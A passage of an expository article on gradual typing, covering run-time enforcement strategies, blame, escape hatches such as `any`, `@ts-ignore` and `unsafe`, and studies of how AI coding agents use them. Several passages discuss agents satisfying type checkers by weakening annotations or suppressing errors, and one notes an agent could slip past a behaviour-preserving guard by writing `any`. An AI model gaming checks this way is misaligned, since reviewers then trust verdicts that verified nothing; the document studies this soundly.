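Siek and Taha distinguish cast errors, which the running program detects and reports, from undetected type errors, which in some languages can corrupt memory or give an attacker a way in. The calculus prevents undetected type errors. However, many dynamically typed languages give much the same assurance without a static checker, and Siek and colleagues concede that cast errors could occur everywhere in an accepted program. They therefore call the theorem unsatisfying and add a stronger one, the blame theorem,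 under which fully typed regions are never at fault for a cast error.

What the checker guarantees by accepting a program therefore depends on the annotations. If a program has full static annotations and no ?, the calculus matches an ordinary typed language, and no cast error can occur. If everything in the program has type ?, a guarantee of "a value of type ?" allows any value. The checker accepts both programs, so someone who sees only that the check passed can't tell whether they have the stronger guarantee, the weaker one, or something in between.

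Run-time detection also depends on the input. In another example from Siek and colleagues, an unannotated function returns a number when its argument is positive and otherwise returns None, Python's value for "nothing". The checker allows a typed routine that estimates slopes to call this function with arguments near 3 or near −3. The routine gets a number near 3, but near −3 it gets None, which causes a cast error.

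### Why designers want the guarantee

The gradual guarantee makes a checker easier to satisfy, which helps the programmers gradual typing was meant for. They convert old programs to typed ones piece by piece, so their code is only partly annotated most of the time. Under the guarantee, removing an annotation never breaks a working program. The checker also accepts an added annotation if it agrees with some fully annotated version that the checker would accept. *Graduality from Embedding-projection Pairs (Extended Version)* (2018) describes the benefit as confidence that behaviour changes only in predictable ways when programmers move code between the typed and untyped styles. *First-order Gradual Information Flow Types with Gradual Guarantees* (2020) adds that programmers shouldn't have to worry about a checker rejecting a safe program because they wrote too few annotations.

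All of these reasons assume a programmer who wants the program to be right and uses annotations to get help. In Siek and Taha's theory, the purpose of the system is to let the programmer control the degree of static checking. They were not trying to constrain someone who cares more about passing the checker than about writing a correct program. An agent told to make the checker pass may be in that position without any intent to deceive, since removing an annotation can satisfy the instruction as well as fixing the code.

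A language that breaks the guarantee can still let a programmer satisfy the checker by removing annotations. Siek and colleagues pointed out that the first gradual calculus broke the static half of it. Siek and Taha had extended the calculus with reference cells, which hold a value that the program can change, and their rules did not allow a cell of type Ref Int where the program expected Ref ?. A programmer who changed Ref Int to Ref ? in an annotation could therefore get a new rejection, but replacing the whole type with ? still worked.

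TS\*, a typed layer over JavaScript designed to protect against security vulnerabilities, violates the dynamic half of the gradual guarantee. Siek and colleagues test it on a small framework that calls a function supplied by a client. The program returns true with no annotations and with full annotations. If only the framework is annotated, the program stops with an error, because TS\* refuses to treat the client's untyped function as a function from booleans to booleans. A programmer adding types therefore has to annotate both sides together to keep the program working. This is inconvenient for an honest programmer, but it doesn't stop one who wants to avoid the checks, because the program still runs with no annotations.

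## What happens at run time when typed and untyped code meet

In the gradually typed calculus, the compiler inserts a cast wherever the checker relied on the unknown type, and the program stops with a cast error if a value has the wrong type. Real languages keep all, some or none of these run-time checks. That choice needn't affect which programs the checker accepts, but it determines what an accepted program does when a value contradicts an annotation. *Typed–Untyped Interactions* (Greenman, Dimoulas and Felleisen, 2023) compares six strategies for handling such values. Full languages exist for three of them: Natural, Transient and Erasure.

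### The price list under each strategy

Suppose the shop's web form delivers prices as text, and untyped code passes them to `total`:

```typescript
const prices: any = ["10", "20"];
total(prices);   // accepted
```

The checker accepts the call because `any` is consistent with `number[]`. The call is a boundary because it passes the list from untyped code into typed code.

Typed Racket uses the Natural strategy, which checks the whole value at the boundary. In a Racket version of this program, the check confirms that the value is a list, then checks its elements in order. The first element is text, so the program stops before any line of `total` runs. Racket's ordinary lists can't change, so one pass is enough. Data that can change, such as a JavaScript array, would also need checks on later reads and writes.

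Reticulated Python, an experimental version of Python with gradual types, uses Transient. A Transient check looks only at a value's outermost shape, for instance whether it is a list, an integer or a function. As Vitousek, Siek and Chaudhuri (2019), in *Optimizing and Evaluating Transient Gradual Typing*, explain, the compiler makes up for these shallow checks by inserting many of them. It puts one at the start of every function body for each argument, one after every call, and one wherever typed code takes a value out of a data structure. If prices are whole numbers of pence, the rewritten `total` looks roughly like this:

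```python
def total(prices):
    check(prices, list)     # is this a list?
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        check(p, int)       # is this element an integer?
        result = result + p
    return result
```

The list `["10", "20"]` passes the first check. The loop then takes out "10", the second check fails, and the program stops. Plain Python would have stopped one step later, at the addition. The check makes more difference where Python allows the operation. For example, doubling a price with `p * 2` turns "10" into "1010" in plain Python, without any error.

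TypeScript uses Erasure. Its compiler deletes the annotations and leaves ordinary JavaScript, which joins the prices as text, as in the earlier "034" example, and returns "01020". The function is annotated as returning a number, and the checker has already approved the rest of the program on that assumption. If the shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 or more, the test `total(prices) >= 50` converts "01020" to 1020, and an order worth 30 ships free without an error message.

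### Wrappers for functions

A program can inspect a list, but it can't find out by inspection whether a function will always return numbers. Natural therefore places a wrapper around any function that crosses a boundary, and the wrapper checks each call. Wadler (2015), in *A complement to blame*, gives the rule, where f is the original function and w is the argument of a call:

```
(f : A → B ⇒ A′ → B′) w  ↦  (f (w : A′ ⇒ A)) : B ⇒ B′
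```

The wrapped function takes an argument of type A′, but f takes one of type A, so the rule casts the argument from A′ to A before calling f. It then casts the result from B to B′.

Suppose typed code imports an untyped function `discount` and declares its type as Int → Int, which casts the function from ? → ? to Int → Int. When typed code calls `discount` with 10, one cast tags the argument as an integer, the function runs, and a second cast checks that the result is an integer. If `discount` returns the text "9", the program stops at that check. A faulty `discount` can stay in the program for months without causing an error if nobody calls it or if every call happens to return an integer.

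Transient checks that `discount` is a function when typed code receives it, and checks the result of each call that typed code makes, but it doesn't wrap the function. If typed code then passes `discount` to an untyped part of the program, Transient doesn't check the calls made there. Natural still checks them, because its wrapper stays on the function.

### Values that typed code never reads

The same gap affects data. Here a typed function passes the price list along without looking inside it:

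```python
def checkout(prices: List[int]) -> None:
    print_invoice(prices)     # print_invoice is untyped
```

Natural would reject `["10", "20"]` when it is passed to `checkout`. Transient checks only that the value is a list, then accepts it. Because `checkout` never reads an element, no later check examines one, and the strings reach `print_invoice`. The outcome then depends on what that function does with them.

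Greenman and colleagues give a more realistic case. A Python library for fetching web pages accepts a timeout as a pair of numbers, and a thin typed module describes that interface correctly. A client passes a pair containing an integer and the string "zero". Reticulated Python checks only that the timeout is a pair and passes it to the untyped library, which fails when it tries to use "zero" as a number, just as it would without types. The call to the typed module still appears in the stack trace, which gives the programmer a hint. If the library had stored the pair and used it later, the trace would not include that call.

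Whether Transient catches a mistake can also depend on annotations in somebody else's code. Greenman and Felleisen (2018), in *A Spectrum of Type Soundness and Performance*, describe passing a list of text to a typed statistics function that expects a list of numbers. The function leaves the arithmetic to library routines and never extracts a number itself. If those routines have suitable type annotations, a Transient check stops the program. If they don't, but the arithmetic operations they use check their inputs, the underlying language reports an error. Otherwise the function returns a meaningless number. A programmer who reads only the statistics function can't tell which will happen.

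Erasure can let values of the wrong type through even in Python or Racket, where adding text to a number causes an error, because types often draw distinctions that the language's own operations ignore. If a type allows only non-negative whole numbers, say for a count of votes, and −2 arrives from untyped code, addition accepts it. Greenman and Felleisen point out that the missing check could change the result of an election.

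### Soundness and complete monitoring

Greenman and colleagues use one statement of type soundness for all six strategies. As in the gradually typed calculus, an expression of type τ may run forever, stop with a permitted error, or produce a value, which must match F(τ), the part of the type that the strategy guarantees. For Natural, F(τ) is τ itself, so an expression of type `number[]` can only produce a list of numbers. For Transient, F(τ) is only the outermost shape of τ, so the same expression can produce any list. Under Erasure, it can produce any value, including the text "01020".

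Even full soundness guarantees almost nothing about untyped code. Greenman's *Complete Monitors for Gradual Types* gives the example of a clickable plot. An untyped client supplies a function for an untyped library to call when the user clicks. A typed interface between them declares that the function receives a pair of numbers, and the function relies on this. But the library passes it an object describing the mouse event. A language can allow this call and still be type sound, because both the library and the function are untyped.

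Complete monitoring closes this gap. A language has it if every interaction between typed and untyped code is checked against the types, including interactions that arise only while the program runs. Greenman and colleagues define this formally by labeling each value with its owner, the component of the program responsible for it. A value that passes a full check at a boundary gets a new owner in place of the old one. A value that crosses without a full check or a wrapper keeps its old owner and gains another. Complete monitoring holds if no run produces a value with two owners. A language with complete monitoring wraps the click function where it crosses the typed interface, and the wrapper stops the mouse event.

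Natural has both full soundness and complete monitoring. Transient has only the weaker form of soundness, which covers a value's outermost shape, and lacks complete monitoring. Erasure has neither. The comparison also includes a theoretical strategy called Forgetful, which removes a function's wrapper when the function leaves typed code. Forgetful is fully sound but not a complete monitor, so full soundness does not imply complete monitoring.

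The strategies can also be ranked by the errors they detect. Any program that stops with an error under Erasure also stops under Transient, and any that stops under Transient also stops under Natural. The reverse is not true in either case, as `total` and `checkout` show.

Greenman and Felleisen proved that under erasure, if a program in their model has no boundaries with untyped code, its results match their static types even though nothing checks them at run time. They remark that a disciplined programmer who avoids untyped libraries can rely on this. The proof requires a sound static type system, so it does not cover TypeScript, whose type system is unsound.

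### Vigilance

Gierczak, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Gradually Typed Languages Should Be Vigilant!*, argue that neither soundness nor complete monitoring determines whether a language enforces its types. Soundness concerns only the type that the current context expects, not the types a value had earlier. Complete monitoring specifies where checks must occur but not what they must test, so a language whose checks all did nothing could still satisfy it.

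Their alternative, vigilance, requires every value to behave according to every type in its typing history, the list of types it has acquired during the run. In one of their examples, untyped code passes an image to a cropping function annotated as taking and returning a PNG. The cropped image then goes back to untyped code, where it has the unknown type, but PNG is still in its history. In a vigilant language, the untyped code can therefore save the image to a file as a PNG without testing the format first.

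Natural is vigilant for ordinary types and Transient is not, as the earlier comparison would lead one to expect. For a simpler type system that records only outermost shapes, Gierczak and colleagues found that Transient is vigilant and Natural is not. A checker that records only that a value is a function accepts calls with unsuitable arguments. Under Transient, each function checks the shape of its arguments wherever it is called, which gives it some protection. Natural relies on casts where an ordinary checker would identify a boundary between typed and less precisely typed code, and some of these calls have no such cast.

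Transient therefore enforces a coherent set of types, but a weaker set than the programmer wrote. In Reticulated Python, an annotation of `List[int]` is best read as guaranteeing a list, but not that its elements are integers. Sometimes the shape checks together guarantee more. For example, if a function splits an image in two, crops each half with a function whose result Transient checks is a PNG, and returns the pair, then both halves must be PNGs. Gierczak and colleagues designed a type system that tracks such facts and used it to prove that a compiler can safely leave out some of the checks.

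### Blame

When a check fails, the programmer still has to find the cause. In 2009 Philip Wadler and Robert Findler published a calculus in which every cast has a label, p, used to assign responsibility for a failure. Blame on p means the fault lies with the value inside the cast, while blame on the complement, written p̄, means it lies with the surrounding code. In the wrapper rule, the cast on the result keeps the label p, but the cast on the argument gets p̄ because the surrounding code supplied the argument.

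Their blame theorem concerns a cast from A to B with label p. Using ⊑ for "at least as precise as", it has two main parts:

- If A ⊑ B, the cast never blames p.
- If B ⊑ A, the cast never blames p̄.

In both cases the more precisely typed side is not to blame, as in Wadler's motto for the theorem, "well-typed programs can't be blamed". The cast on `discount` goes from ? → ? to the more precise Int → Int, so any failure is blamed on `discount`, not the typed code that imported it. When untyped code calls `total` with a list of text, the blame falls on the caller.

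The theorem takes the annotations as given, but annotations can be wrong. Greenman and colleagues describe a typed interface to a Racket library for web addresses. The interface stated that the library would pass text to a function supplied by the client, but the library passed a structured address. Typed Racket stopped the program and blamed the library's interface, with the caveat "assuming the contract is correct". The library had worked this way for years, and the mistake was in the new type. If an agent adds a wrong annotation to an old, correct function, the error message may likewise direct a reviewer to the function.

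In *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types* (2021), Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues used a simulated programmer to test whether blame helps people find bugs. They introduced small faults, such as swapped arguments or a reversed condition, into ten Typed Racket programs. They then removed the types from some modules and ran the program. The simulated programmer read the error message, added types to the module the message pointed to, and ran the program again. The search succeeded when the static checker rejected the module that contained the fault. The experiment covered 72,192 such scenarios and took about three and a half years of computing time.

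The search succeeded in 85–90% of scenarios with blame, under both Natural and Transient. It succeeded in just under 80% under Erasure, where the simulated programmer had only the language's ordinary error and stack trace. Natural with blame succeeded where Erasure failed in almost 12% of scenarios, and Transient with blame in almost 9%. In most successful searches, the simulated programmer had to add types to only one module. Lazarek and colleagues concluded that blame helps, but less than the theory had led researchers to expect.

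Those margins probably understate the value of run-time checks, since the experiment included only faults that cause an error under Erasure. This excluded faults like the "01020" total, which produces a wrong answer and no error. Lazarek and colleagues acknowledge this bias. In a smaller version on three of the programs, they included any fault that Natural detects, and the preliminary results suggest a much larger advantage for Natural. Neither version covered wrong annotations on correct code. A real programmer would also have to work out which types to add, whereas the simulated one had typed modules ready to swap in.

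### The cost of checking, and why industry erases types

Run-time checks slow programs down, and for some years this looked like a fatal objection to them. *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (Takikawa et al., 2016) timed Typed Racket programs with every combination of typed and untyped modules, which is 2ᴺ combinations for a program with N modules. Some combinations ran over 100 times slower than the untyped program. On one small program, a prime-number sieve, the average slowdown was also about 100 times.

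Greenman and Felleisen later compared all three strategies on the same ten programs. The worst mixture under Natural ran 1,073 times slower than under Erasure, while Transient's worst was about 20 times slower. Natural's largest slowdowns came from functions that crossed boundaries repeatedly, because each crossing added a wrapper and every later call had to pass through all the wrappers. Fully typed programs did much better because they had few boundaries to check and the compiler could use their types to produce faster code. Several ran faster under Natural than under Erasure. The largest slowdowns were therefore in partly converted programs, which gradual typing was designed to support.

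Better compilers have since reduced the overhead. Bauman and colleagues (2017), in *Sound gradual typing only mostly dead*, ran the Racket programs on Pycket, a compiler that observes a program as it runs and optimises the paths it uses most. Pycket greatly reduced the overhead and in many cases removed it. Vitousek and colleagues obtained similar results for Transient. Their ten Reticulated Python programs ran 2.21 times slower on average than untyped versions, and the slowest mixture took about six times as long. An analysis that removed redundant checks cut the average overhead to 6%. Adding PyPy, a Python system that optimises programs as they run, cut it to zero.

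Vitousek and colleagues had switched blame tracking off for these measurements. Lazarek and colleagues measured Transient's blame tracking in a Racket version and found that it slowed programs by a factor of 133 on average and 560 at worst. Transient can therefore report an error with little overhead, but it can't yet report the responsible boundaries without slowing programs severely.

Most industrial type systems erase types, and Greenman and colleagues list several reasons besides speed. The static checker can find mistakes, and editors can use the types to complete code and rename things safely, without run-time enforcement. Annotated programs follow the underlying language's rules exactly, so programmers don't have to learn new ones. Wrappers could change how programs behave, because a wrapped object may fail a test of whether it is the same as the original. TypeScript's designers also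 had no control over the browsers that run its output, which have no support for its types.

Static Python is an exception from industry, built by engineers at Meta for Instagram's Python web server. *Gradual Soundness* (Lu, Greenman and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Static Python offers two kinds of type for some data structures. A shallow type such as `Dict[str, int]` describes an ordinary Python dictionary. Static Python checks that the value is a dictionary when it enters typed code, and checks each entry when typed code reads it, much as Transient does. The concrete type `CheckedDict[str, int]` describes a special dictionary that records the types of its keys and values.

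If the shop kept its prices in a concrete dictionary, untyped code that tried to store "10" as a price would fail immediately. Typed code could then read every price without a check. A function that receives the dictionary needs only one quick type comparison, however many prices the dictionary holds. But a concrete dictionary is not interchangeable with an ordinary one, so once a function requires a concrete dictionary, the programmer has to change every place that creates a dictionary for that function, and often other functions as well. Static Python is also stricter than the gradual guarantee allows, so replacing part of a type with the unknown type can cause a new error.

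By 2022, Instagram's engineers had added Static Python types to hundreds of the server's thousands of modules, but had used concrete or primitive types in only a few dozen. At full load, the server handled 3.7% more requests per second, because the optimisations that the types made possible saved more time than the checks took. While building a formal model of the language, Lu and colleagues also found 21 significant problems in the implementation, five of which broke soundness. The speed gain depends on a version of Python that Meta modified for the purpose, with its own compiler, so projects that run on standard Python don't get it just by adding annotations.

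### Elixir's use of existing checks

Elixir, a language for systems that handle many tasks at once, has a type system that inserts no run-time checks and is still designed to be sound. Its programs run on the Erlang virtual machine, which already tests the operands of many operations. In *Guard Analysis and Safe Erasure Gradual Typing*, Castagna and Duboc (2024) set out a method that takes these tests into account during static checking. Take two functions whose argument should be a tuple, a fixed group of values, with an integer in second place:

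```elixir
def second(x), do: elem(x, 1)
def inc_second(x), do: elem(x, 1) + 1
```

Elixir counts positions from 0, so `elem(x, 1)` is the second value in `x`. Suppose a programmer declares that `second` and `inc_second` both return an integer, then calls them with an argument of unknown type. `second` returns whatever is in that position, so the checker gives the result the unknown type despite the declaration. `inc_second` performs an addition, and the virtual machine tests both operands. If the call returns at all, it returns an integer, so the checker can safely use that type.

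Castagna and Duboc call a function like `inc_second` strong. The checker classifies a function as strong if, given arguments outside its declared type, the function would still either return a result of the promised type or fail. A programmer can make `second` strong by adding the guard `when is_integer(elem(x, 1))`, a condition that the virtual machine tests before running the function. Elixir programmers often write such guards anyway.

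The method guarantees that an expression of type t runs forever, produces a value of type t, or fails a check made by the virtual machine or written by the programmer. An Elixir version of `total` would stop at `0 + "10"`. The same method would achieve much less for JavaScript, where addition accepts text. A sound checker would have to treat the sum of two unknown values as possibly text, and many programs would need extra tests to be accepted.

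### What run-time checks add to the checker's verdict

Under Erasure, a value that contradicts an annotation can travel unnoticed through a partly typed program that the static checker has accepted. Under Natural, the program stops at the boundary and reports the mismatch. The shop would then have a failed checkout, which somebody will investigate, instead of a stream of wrong invoices. TypeScript programmers can get some of this protection by validating data with a library as it enters typed code, but the type checker doesn't require them to.

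The program's inputs determine when a run-time check reports a mismatch. If a test passes `["10", "20"]` to `total`, the team finds the problem before release. If an agent wrote tests only with lists of numbers, a customer will be the first to trigger the check. Stopping the program can also do damage. Suppose somebody has corrected `settle` to pay the supplier, and the supplier's balance arrives as text. Under Transient, the function deducts the invoice from the shop's account, then stops when it reads the supplier's balance, before adding the payment.

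Run-time checks also enforce only the annotations in the code. If an agent replaces `number[]` with the unknown type in the definition of `total`, even Natural has no list type to check at the boundary, and the outcome depends on how the language's addition operator handles text.

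## Escape hatches in everyday languages and how AI agents use them

An escape hatch is a language feature that makes the type checker accept code it has not verified. Writing the unknown type in place of `number[]` is one example. TypeScript, Python and Ruby each have several escape hatches, and only some leave a mark in the source that a reviewer can search for.

### Five kinds of escape hatch

A value of TypeScript's unknown type, `any`, supports every operation:

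```typescript
const price: any = "10";
price.applyDiscount(5);   // accepted, fails at run time
```

A function parameter with no annotation usually gets the type `any` too, unless the project turns on a setting called `noImplicitAny`, which makes the checker report it. (Confusingly, TypeScript also has a type spelled `unknown`. It accepts every value but allows almost no operation until the program has tested what the value is.)

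An unchecked assertion states a type for a single expression. A page of official examples, TypeScript's *Soundness*, includes this one:

```typescript
const usersAge = ("23" as any) as number;
```

The variable has type `number` but holds text. The assertion has to go through `any` because TypeScript rejects a direct one between types this different. The exclamation mark in `order.coupon!` makes a smaller assertion, that the coupon is not missing. Java and C# check casts at run time, but TypeScript erases its assertions along with its types.

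A suppression comment discards whatever errors the checker finds on the next line:

```typescript
// @ts-ignore
const sum = total(["3", "4"]);   // accepted
```

The variant `@ts-expect-error` does the same, except that the checker reports an error if the line contains none. A programmer who fixes the underlying problem therefore has to delete the comment.

Library declarations can also be wrong. For the earlier library that returned prices as text, the faulty line might look like this:

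```typescript
export function fetchPrices(): number[];
```

Every call to `fetchPrices` now has the wrong type, although nothing in the calling code looks suspicious. Feldthaus and Møller studied this problem in *Checking correctness of TypeScript interfaces for JavaScript libraries* (2014), within two years of TypeScript's release.

Finally, some of TypeScript's ordinary typing rules are unsound by design. Here is a way to break `total` without `any`, an assertion or a comment:

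```typescript
const prices: number[] = [3, 4];
const mixed: (number | string)[] = prices;   // accepted
mixed.push("5");                             // accepted
total(prices);                               // accepted, returns "75"
```

The second line gives the same list another name, whose type also allows text. Reading through the new name is safe, but writing through it can put text into a list of numbers. Reading a list can also go wrong, because TypeScript gives `prices[10]` the type `number` even when the list has only two elements. A stricter setting adds "or undefined" to the type of every such read. According to the TypeScript FAQ, this applies even when the code has just checked the list's length, because the list could have changed since.

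Python has close counterparts to most of these features, and so does Sorbet, a gradual type checker for Ruby that the payments company Stripe uses:

| Escape hatch | TypeScript | Python | Ruby with Sorbet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown type | `any` | `Any` | `T.untyped` |
| Assertion | `as`, `!` | `cast` | `T.cast` |
| Suppression | `@ts-ignore`, `@ts-expect-error` | `# type: ignore` | `# typed: false`, for a whole file |
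| Library declarations | `.d.ts` files | `.pyi` files | RBI files |

The built-in rules differ more. Python's checkers reject the line that gives the price list a second name, because the typing rules do not allow a list of integers to be used as a list that can hold integers or text. Sorbet differs mainly at run time, when it checks many of the types that TypeScript and Python ignore.

### How one unchecked value spreads

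Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format for lists and records. The built-in function `JSON.parse` converts such text into a value. Nothing about the type `string` reveals what a particular piece of text contains, so TypeScript's own declaration gives the result the type `any`. Here a shop loads an order:

```typescript
type Order = { prices: number[]; coupon: string };

function loadOrder(text: string): Order {
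  const data = JSON.parse(text);    // any
  return data.order;                // any, accepted as an Order
}

const order = loadOrder('{"order": {"prices": ["10", "20"]}}');
const due = total(order.prices);    // typed number, holds "01020"
const code = order.coupon.trim();   // typed string, stops the program
```

*Understanding TypeScript* (Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen, 2014) sets out the rules behind this. If an expression has type `any`, reading a property of it, calling it or indexing into it also gives `any`. So `data.order` passes, and the misspelling `data.ordr` would too. The `return` line passes because `any` is consistent with `Order`.

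After that line, the unknown type disappears. The checker gives `order` the type `Order`, `due` the type `number` and `code` the type `string`, even though the prices are still text and the coupon doesn't exist. An editor displays those types when someone hovers over the names. The word `any` appears only in the comments, so searching the rest of the program for it finds nothing.

Sorbet's documentation shows the same problem in Ruby. A typed method reads a person's name from a class that nobody has annotated yet and returns the name's length. The name has type `T.untyped`, so its length does too, and Sorbet accepts the method whether its signature declares an integer or, by mistake, a string. But Sorbet also wraps each method that has a signature in run-time checks, so the mistaken signature causes an error the first time the method runs. The documentation says that when a program passes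 the static check alone, "it's not clear how confident we can be in the typechecker's assessment".

### TypeScript's deliberate unsoundness

TypeScript's published design goals exclude a sound or "provably correct" type system. The stated aim is to balance correctness and productivity.

Bierman and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, call this a conscious decision. They explain that programmers use TypeScript to describe large amounts of existing JavaScript, and a checker that rejected common JavaScript habits would have been useless to them. One such habit is writing objects that accept fewer kinds of input than their general type does. In the paper's example, a `Person` can eat anything, while a `Vegetarian` eats only vegetables and carries a lunch made of them. A sound checker would refuse to treat a `Vegetarian` as a `Person`, since some code might then feed it meat. TypeScript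 allows it because programs that give each object its own lunch work correctly.

To find where soundness fails, Bierman and colleagues divided a core of TypeScript in two. The safe part allows an assertion only when the checker can already confirm it, and it never converts `any` back to another type. They state a preservation theorem for this part. The full version adds unsafe rules for unchecked assertions, `any` and the looser treatment of objects and function parameters. These rules make the compatibility relation between types non-transitive, as consistency also is in Siek and Taha's calculus. They show that the relation matches a version of consistency extended to objects, so the argument that weaker annotations satisfy the checker carries over to this core. The core covers an early version of TypeScript, without generics (types that take other types as parameters).

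They also found some unintended inconsistencies, which they reported to the TypeScript team, but these were minor, and the large holes were deliberate.

*Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript* (Rastogi, Swamy, Bierman and colleagues, 2015) showed that soundness was technically possible. It presented a "safe" compiler mode that combined stricter static rules with run-time checks and still produced plain JavaScript. TypeScript itself kept its permissive rules and full type erasure.

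Bierman and colleagues thought the result was more than adequate for finding bugs and supporting editors, but perhaps not for applications that need precise guarantees, such as security. Relying on the checker to verify code that nobody has read is closer to the second use.

### Rust's marked regions

Rust's compiler rules out a class of memory errors, such as using memory that the program has already released. Some correct programs need operations that the compiler can't verify, and Rust confines these to blocks that begin with the word `unsafe`:

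```rust
let prices = vec![3, 4, 5];
let first = unsafe { *prices.get_unchecked(0) };
```

The function `get_unchecked` reads an element without testing whether the position exists, and the compiler rejects a call to it outside an `unsafe` block. The compiler still checks types inside the block. The programmer is responsible only for ensuring that the list has an element at position 0. If it doesn't, the harm can surface far away, outside any `unsafe` block, just as the false `Order` caused trouble outside `loadOrder`. But whoever investigates has a short list of places to look in the project's own files, though libraries may contain `unsafe` blocks too.

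Explicit escape hatches can be found with a simple text search. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) describes agents that translate old C programs into Rust and, after editing, call a tool that counts the word `unsafe` in each file. The tool is a plain text search, so it also counts the word in comments. No equally simple search would have found the `any` returned by `JSON.parse`.

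The `unsafe` keyword also makes it easy to measure how often models use this escape hatch. In *AdaTrans* (2026), a language model translates C into Rust and repairs the errors the compiler reports. Only 1.19% of the translated programs that passed validation contained an `unsafe` block, and less than 0.1% of the generated lines were inside one. The rate was similar for a model without the repair system, at 1.05% of programs. Another translator in the comparison put 97.94% of its lines inside `unsafe` blocks, which lets the code compile but loses most of the benefit of moving to Rust.

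### Counting `any` in agents' pull requests

The most direct evidence on TypeScript comes from *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026). The study uses AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025). AIDev covers five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

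To find pull requests that changed how a TypeScript program uses types, Lee and colleagues began with 33,596 from agents and 5,080 from people. They searched the descriptions, changed lines and file names for text patterns, which narrowed these to 1,083 and 655. One instance of GPT-4o then judged whether each remaining change was type-related, and another instance reviewed the judgement. This left 545 from agents and 269 from people. On 50 examples that two researchers had labelled by hand, the full procedure classified every one correctly, compared with 74% for the text patterns alone.

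The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, and the human ones 0.24 times. Lee and colleagues describe agents as nine times more likely to introduce `any`, but nine is the ratio of the two averages, which doesn't show that agents' pull requests were nine times as likely to contain one. Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.32, which is fairly small by the usual convention. The averages differ by 1.92, so the standard deviation must be about 6. Since no pull request can add fewer than zero, a spread that wide around such low averages means that a minority of pull requests added a great many. The difference is still very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 2.33 × 10⁻⁷).

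The agents also varied. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed, and Codex 2.34. Copilot removed more than it added.

Lee and colleagues also counted other type features, including type assertions and the exclamation mark that asserts a value is present. Agents used both more often than people did, but they also used more of the features that make code safer. The agents' pull requests averaged between 5.50 and 6.74 different advanced type features, depending on the agent, compared with 2.66 for people. Cohen's d for this difference was 1.45, far larger than for `any`. The same pattern would appear if the agents' pull requests simply contained more typed code.

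That possibility matters because the study counts `any` per pull request, not per line. If an agent typically added 900 lines of TypeScript and a person 100, and both used `any` equally often per line, the agent's count would be nine times higher. Those figures are only illustrative, but *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) did find that agents' and people's pull requests differ in how much code they change and how the changes are spread. The two groups may also have worked on different tasks, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. And some of the "human" code probably came from a model. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, point out that agents leave visible traces in a repository, whereas older AI tools that complete a programmer's lines do not.

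The counts miss some escape hatches. A text pattern that looks for the word `any` can't find values that have the type `any` without the word appearing in the code, like the parsed order. Lee and colleagues also left out declaration files.

Their most surprising result concerns acceptance. Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' type-related pull requests and only 25.3% of the human ones, which looks as if reviewers were waving through the worse code. The rejection rates change the picture:

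| Pull requests | Accepted | Rejected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, type-related TypeScript | 45.8% | 42.6% | 11.6% |
| People, type-related TypeScript | 25.3% | 2.6% | 72.1% |
| People, all kinds, in the original AIDev study | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% |

Nearly three quarters of the human pull requests had no outcome. Among pull requests with an outcome, projects accepted about 91% of the human ones and 52% of the agents'. In the wider collection, Li, Zhang and Hassan found that projects accepted 76.8% of human pull requests and 38.2% to 65.3% of agents', depending on the agent, which is the opposite order from the one Lee and colleagues report. The human sample in the type-related comparison is unusual, so the comparison can't support the conclusion that reviewers prefer agents' work or overlook its type problems.

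In 2025, agents added more `any` per pull request than people did, but it is not known how much of the gap would remain after adjusting for pull request size and task.

### Suppressions under a guard

A raw count also treats every escape hatch as a fault. In *AgenticTyper*, Pohle (2026) gave agents a job in which many escape hatches were unavoidable. The agents had to add type checking to two old JavaScript systems from a building-management software company, about 81,000 lines in all, without changing what the programs did. They could add types in comments, which have no effect at run time. After each edit, an automatic check converted the code to plain JavaScript, compared it with the original output and alerted the agent to any difference.

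The guard stops the agent from changing the program just to make an error disappear, but it also stops the agent from fixing real bugs. When the agent couldn't resolve an error within these limits, it inserted `@ts-expect-error` with a label. In the label, it flagged suspected bugs for human review and gave a neutral explanation for valid patterns that TypeScript couldn't type, such as a deliberate conversion between text and numbers.

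The checker initially reported 633 errors. Ten parallel agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, dealt with every one in about 20 minutes for $25, while an experienced developer had needed a full working day. On average over three runs, the agents left 383 suppressions that Pohle judged necessary and 26 that they could have avoided by tracing the error further. In some avoidable cases, an agent suppressed an error at several places where the program used a faulty value, when one suppression comment where the value originated would have been enough.

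The result is more useful to a reviewer than the unchecked original because each comment gives a location and a reason. By Lee and colleagues' way of counting, though, it would look like terrible code, with hundreds of errors hidden in one afternoon. An agent could also get past the guard by writing `any` in a type comment, which leaves the JavaScript output unchanged. This first phase did not require explicit types everywhere, and Pohle leaves it to later work to measure how much code received a real type.

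### Evidence on newer models

The agents in Lee and colleagues' study are old for this field. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agents' pull requests in this version of AIDev date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Claude Code wrote only 459 of the 33,596. By May 2026 the mix was very different. Amplifying's *TypeScript Coding Agents*, a provisional index of public GitHub activity, attributes 806,000 TypeScript pull requests to agents in that month, 21.7% of the total, and the largest share to Claude Code.

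No comparable count of `any` seems to exist for the models of 2026. The closest source is Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?*, an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations between January and June 2026 in Amazon's own coding tool. It covers seven Claude models and counts the errors that type checkers and similar tools reported when a model asked for a check. The average fell from 3.01 errors per checked file for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.29 for Sonnet 4.6. The averages for the Opus models rose and fell between 1.21 and 1.82.

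Fewer errors could mean better code, but a model would also lower the count by using `any` more freely. The count also depends heavily on how strict the checker is. In Kiro's comparison of languages, 8.6% of TypeScript files had at least one error with Claude Opus 4.6, against 1.6% of JavaScript files. Kiro attributes the low JavaScript figure to the lack of checking rather than better code.

### Need, imitation and silencing

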